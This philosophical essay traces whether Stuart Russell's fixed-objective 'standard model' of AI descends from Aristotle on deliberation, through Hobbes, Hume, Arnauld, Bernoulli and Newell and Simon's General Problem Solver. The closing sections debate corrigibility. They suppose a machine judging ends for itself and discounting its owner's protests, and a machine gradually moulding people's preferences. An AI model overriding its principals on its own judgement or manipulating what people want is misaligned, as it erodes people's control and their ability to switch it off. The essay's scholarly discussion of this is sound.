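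Sparks and Wright, who say they are not offering a definitive interpretation of Aristotle, claim that he thinks it impossible to deliberate well in the service of a bad end. This needs qualifying, since Aristotle says that a clever bad man will reach what he set out to get and so "will have deliberated correctly", though he will have got himself a great evil. Aristotle denies him only *excellence* in deliberation. Sparks and Wright also say that, for Aristotle, people who deliberate look for what constitutes an end and not for what would cause it. This goes too far, because the physician's rubbing is an ordinary cause of warmth. Russell describes a real part of Aristotle's account, the part that applies to good and bad people alike.

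A clever person who pursued a good target that someone else gave him would be useful, but Aristotle would not call him practically wise. Aristotle considers a similar case when he asks why people shouldn't just obey those who have practical wisdom, as patients get well without studying medicine. He replies that someone can do everything the law orders and still not be just, if he does it unwillingly or for some other reason. A good person has to choose good actions for their own sake, and only a good person can see what is best, because vice distorts people's view of the starting-points. Aristotle would presumably not call a machine with a perfect objective wise either.

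## Whether the line runs from Aristotle to modern AI

Russell's remaining claim is that Aristotle influenced later thinkers. Two accounts of practical reasoning may resemble each other because the later author read the earlier one, because both authors learned from somebody else, or because both watched people making plans and described what they saw. The best evidence of influence is a later author quoting Aristotle's passage, arguing with it or naming him as a source.

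In his 2022 essay, Russell traces the chain through Antoine Arnauld (1662), Pierre Rémond de Montmort (1713), Daniel Bernoulli (1738), and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) to the early AI researchers. His endnotes give the title of each work from 1662 to 1944 but don't cite any passage where those authors discuss Aristotle on deliberation.

### Aquinas, Hobbes and Hume

Some later writers did take up Aristotle's formula. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, asks in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, q. 14, a. 2) whether people deliberate about ends or only about means, and he answers, as Aristotle did, that they deliberate only about means. He cites the church father Gregory of Nyssa as his authority, but the words he quotes come from Nemesius, a bishop who had drawn on Aristotle. So by Aquinas's time the formula was already circulating under other people's names.

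Aquinas adds that the end in one inquiry may be a means in another, and so open to deliberation. A patient choosing a treatment takes health as his end, but he can also deliberate about whether to risk his health to rescue a friend. Aquinas also thinks that everyone's ultimate end is happiness, and that perfect happiness consists in seeing God. He passed on Aristotle's sentence but did not add the idea that a person's end is whatever he happens to want.

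That idea is much easier to find in Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes deliberation as a series of appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, that continues until the person acts or gives up. He defines the will as the last appetite in the series. Hobbes concludes that animals deliberate too, which Aristotle denies, and he rejects the medieval definition of the will as a *rational* appetite. He says people call a thing good because they desire it. In chapter 11 he says there is no ultimate end or greatest good of the kind "the old moral philosophers" wrote about.

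Hobbes inherited part of his account from Aristotle, namely the list of things people can deliberate about. He says that people don't deliberate about the past, or about what they believe to be impossible. But he got his view of ends by contradicting the tradition that came from Aristotle.

David Hume goes further in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (2.3.3), where he says that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions". Someone can discover by reasoning that the thing they want doesn't exist, or that their plan for getting it won't work. Otherwise, Hume argues, what they want is not contrary to reason, even if they would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch their finger.

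Hobbes and Hume are therefore more plausible sources than Aristotle for the claim that ends lie outside reason. Hume fits the rest of Russell's definition poorly, though. He says that preferring what one admits is a lesser good is not contrary to reason, so he would not call somebody irrational for failing to maximise.

### From lotteries to utility

In the last chapter of their *Logic, or the Art of Thinking*, Arnauld and Pierre Nicole say that someone deciding what to do must consider how likely a good or an evil is as well as how large it is. Suppose ten people each put a crown into a lottery and one of them wins all ten. Each player has one chance in ten of gaining nine crowns and nine chances in ten of losing one. Weighted by their chances, the gain and the loss are equal, so the game is fair.

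Russell illustrates the rule in *Human Compatible* with two bets. One offers a 20 per cent chance of $10, worth $2 on average, and the other a 5 per cent chance of $100, worth $5 on average. The second is therefore better, and a gambler who took it repeatedly would come out ahead. The rule supplies a way to do the weighing that Aristotle left to judgement.

Arnauld and Nicole knew Aristotle's work well and criticise his logic at length, but in this chapter they argue from lotteries and people terrified of thunder, not from anything in Aristotle about deliberation. They also don't treat all ends alike. They close the chapter by saying that no worldly advantage can equal salvation, so even a small improvement in one's chances of it is worth more than everything else. For them, someone who calculated perfectly but didn't care about salvation would be making the worst possible mistake.

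Montmort's contribution concerns choices made against an opponent. If a footballer always shoots to the left, the goalkeeper will soon dive that way, so he does better to mix his shots unpredictably. Montmort published a solution of this kind for a card game called le Her, though he got it from a correspondent named Waldegrave. Nothing in this recalls Aristotle, whose example of a physician treating a patient involves no opponent trying to predict the physician's choices.

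Bernoulli saw that average winnings are a poor guide when the sums are large. In another of Russell's examples, one option is $10,000,000 for certain and the other is a 1 per cent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble pays a dollar more on average, but almost anyone would take the certain ten million. Bernoulli's explanation is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more money. He proposed measuring the value of money, its "utility", by the logarithm of a person's total wealth. By this measure, the gamble is worth about as much as a certain gain of $9,650 to someone who starts with $100,000.

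Bernoulli opens his paper with the rule that mathematicians had been using for games of chance, and near the end he acknowledges that the mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar theory before him. He was correcting his own colleagues, so his link to the earlier work on gambling is well documented, unlike his link to Aristotle.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked when it makes sense to attach numbers to preferences. They set out conditions that a person's choices must meet. One is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses *as if* maximising expected utility.

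This settles whether a traveller flying to Rome should go to the airport on Monday and spend the night in the departure lounge, or sleep at home and go on Tuesday. Catching the flight after a night at home is given a utility of 1, and missing it a utility of 0. If he would accept at most a 3 per cent risk of missing the flight to avoid the lounge, catching it after a night there has a utility of 0.97. The Monday plan, if it works 99 times in 100, then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.96. The Tuesday plan works 95 times in 100, so its expected utility is 0.95 and he should go on Monday. If he would accept a 10 per cent risk to avoid the lounge, perhaps because he is only going for a weekend, Monday's expected utility is about 0.89 and he should sleep at home.

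The numbers come entirely from the traveller's own preferences, and the measure is explained by comparison with the way physicists learned to measure heat. Ebenezer the miser meets the conditions as easily as anyone else, since they concern only whether his preferences are consistent. Aristotle, by contrast, asked whether what someone wishes for is really good.

Russell's account is sound from the study of gambling to expected utility, because the later authors were working on problems that the earlier ones had left. Its first step, from Aristotle to Arnauld, is weak. Russell writes that Arnauld "broadened Aristotle's theory", but this describes how the two theories compare, not what Arnauld was trying to do.

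### The General Problem Solver

The most specific claim about Aristotle and AI is in Russell and Norvig's textbook. After quoting the passage on deliberation, they write that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon implemented "Aristotle's algorithm" 2,300 years later in their General Problem Solver (GPS). The sentence appears in at least the second edition (2003) and the third (2010).

Newell and Simon developed GPS in the late 1950s with the programmer J. C. Shaw. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If it cannot yet perform the operation, it makes removing the obstacle a new goal and starts again. Newell and Simon give the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start. It needs a new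 battery, which a repair shop could fit, but the mechanics there don't know he needs one, so he telephones them.

This is very close to Aristotle, since the telephone call that the father thinks of last is the first thing he does. The details differ. GPS compares its current state with its goal at every stage, while Aristotle's deliberator works back from the end. GPS also stops at the first solution it finds, whereas Aristotle advises picking the means that achieves the end "most easily and best". But Russell and Norvig are right if "implemented" means only that the program does roughly what Aristotle described.

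Whether Newell and Simon got the method from Aristotle is a separate question. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes the Logic Theorist, the forerunner of GPS. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic. It too worked backwards. To prove that p implies p, it found a theorem it already had, that p implies "p or p". It then had to prove that "p or p" implies p, which was one of the axioms, so the search ended there.

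Newell and colleagues say that the earlier theories most like theirs are those of the psychologist Otto Selz and of Adriaan de Groot, who had studied how chess players think. They don't mention Aristotle. They also say that the processes in their program are not especially new and are familiar from everyday life and from research on how people solve problems.

GPS drew even more on observing people. Newell and Simon say in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, that many of its basic mechanisms came from careful study of what people said when asked to think aloud while solving a problem. This may be enough to explain the resemblance. If people do work backwards from what they want, Aristotle could have noticed it, and so could Newell and Simon.

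Aristotle's account and modern AI may also share an ancestor in Greek geometrical analysis. Michael Beaney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis*, says that Greek geometry inspired Aristotle and counts three passages where he refers directly to geometrical analysis. The most famous is in the chapter on deliberation. About six centuries after Aristotle, the mathematician Pappus wrote the classic description of the method, which he credited to the geometers Euclid, Apollonius and Aristaeus.

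Polya (1945), in *How to Solve It*, paraphrased Pappus for modern readers and showed that the method works outside mathematics. His example is a man who wants to cross a creek that has risen overnight. The man remembers once crossing a creek on a fallen tree, finds no fallen tree here, and asks how he could bring one down. He reasons backward from walking across, which is the last step he carries out. Polya gets this point from the geometers and does not need Aristotle to make it.

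Newell took every course that Polya taught at Stanford, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) report in *In Pursuit of Mind*. In a memoir of Newell on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024), Simon recalls that Polya's book introduced "many people (including me)" to heuristic, the art of discovery. Yet Laird and Rosenbloom note that Newell never cited Polya in his early work on the two programs, though they suspect an implicit influence. People don't always cite what shaped them, so the silence about Aristotle is only weak evidence that he had no influence. But we know that Newell studied under Polya, and we have no comparable evidence that he used Aristotle's chapter.

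Laird and Rosenbloom also connect Morgenstern to early AI through Newell, who began graduate study at Princeton in 1949 and worked with Morgenstern on game theory there before leaving for the RAND Corporation. Newell did not carry expected utility over into the chess program he designed in 1955. He avoided optimisation and borrowed from psychology instead.

This causes a further difficulty for Russell's story. He says that some early researchers wanted to imitate human thinking, but that the standard model's notion of rationality prevailed. GPS is the textbook's leading example of imitating human thinking, so the program that he and Norvig connect with Aristotle belongs to the approach that, on Russell's account, lost. Maximisation had other routes into AI. Russell himself traces the study of sequences of decisions under uncertainty to economics and operations research in the 1950s.

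Newell and Simon do, however, agree with the standard model about ends. In their lecture they measure a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" in the face of difficulties. Simon had defined rational behaviour in 1972 as behaviour "appropriate to the achievement of given goals", and in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he called reason "wholly instrumental", a gun for hire that can be used for good goals or bad ones.

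Aristotle would recognise Simon's "gun for hire" as cleverness, but he would not accept it as an account of everything reason can do. On this point Simon is much closer to Hume. The route from Hume to Simon is also easier to document. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon started from the logical positivists' view that no set of facts can prove a judgement of value.

### What depends on the pedigree

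Russell's case against fixed objectives depends on how hard they are to specify, not on whether modern AI's standard model descends from Aristotle. He compares the problem to a genie who grants three wishes, where people always need the third to undo the first two.

Russell's replacement also keeps most of the mathematics. Suppose a robot must order tea or coffee for a guest and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the guest prefers coffee. If it cannot find out more, it may as well treat coffee as worth 0.6 and tea as worth 0.4, which is in effect a fixed objective. But if it can ask the guest, it should, because it will then order correctly, which is worth 1. A robot built with the averaged figures as its fixed objective would have no reason to ask. Russell's general point is that averaging over possible objectives is harmless only if no further evidence about the true one is available.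 The argument relies on comparing expected values, as Arnauld did, so Russell is not abandoning the tradition he describes.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) say they think Russell should have moved further from a purely instrumental view of reason. They call his proposal an important retreat from that view, since his machine has to work out which ends to pursue. But it does so only by finding out what people want, and people can want things that are pointless or bad. Wright and Sparks want machines to assess for themselves which ends are good. In their view, a machine that was superb at satisfying human preferences but did things there was no good reason to do would not really be intelligent.

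Russell's earlier answer is that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. In the 2022 essay, he says the objectives "are in us, and not in the machines". This explains whose objectives should count, but it doesn't quite meet the objection. Wright and Sparks say they are not asking for machines with the freedom Kant thought moral agents must have. A machine could have no interests of its own and still assess whether Ebenezer's money is doing him any good.

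It is harder to say what the machine should do if it concludes that the money isn't doing Ebenezer any good. If it acts on that conclusion and is wrong, people again have a powerful machine pursuing a mistaken end. Wright and Sparks reply that a machine that responds to reasons would stay uncertain about ends. They think they can explain why it should, and they find Russell's use of uncertainty ad hoc. But a machine that is uncertain about what is *good* has reason to listen to people only so far as they are good judges of that, and it might decide that Ebenezer is a very bad one. If the machine is instead uncertain about what Ebenezer *wants*, it has to take his protests seriously, because they are evidence of what he wants. Russell's version therefore seems safer for a machine that people may need to switch off.

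Russell openly acknowledges that it has a gap of its own, though, because human preferences change. Babies don't have the preferences of adults, and he suspects that people absorb many of theirs from those around them, which is close to Aristotle's view that habit and upbringing form character. He therefore asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or of 2035, and he worries that it might gradually mould people into wanting things that are easier to provide. Parents and teachers also change what children want, and most people regard some of those changes as improvements. To tell education from manipulation, someone has to judge which new preferences are better, or at least which ways of acquiring them are acceptable. Wright and Sparks can fairly say that this is the reasoning about ends they were asking for.

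Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas use Aristotle differently in *The Lyceum Project* (2024), a white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They argue that people should judge AI by whether it helps them flourish, which for Aristotle involves reasoning for themselves and living together in communities. By that standard, a machine could give people everything they wanted and still harm them, if it deliberated so well on their behalf that they stopped doing it themselves. Russell has the same fear. He cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people let machines run their civilisation and grow feeble, and he thinks this decline would be hard to avoid because "exertion is tiring".
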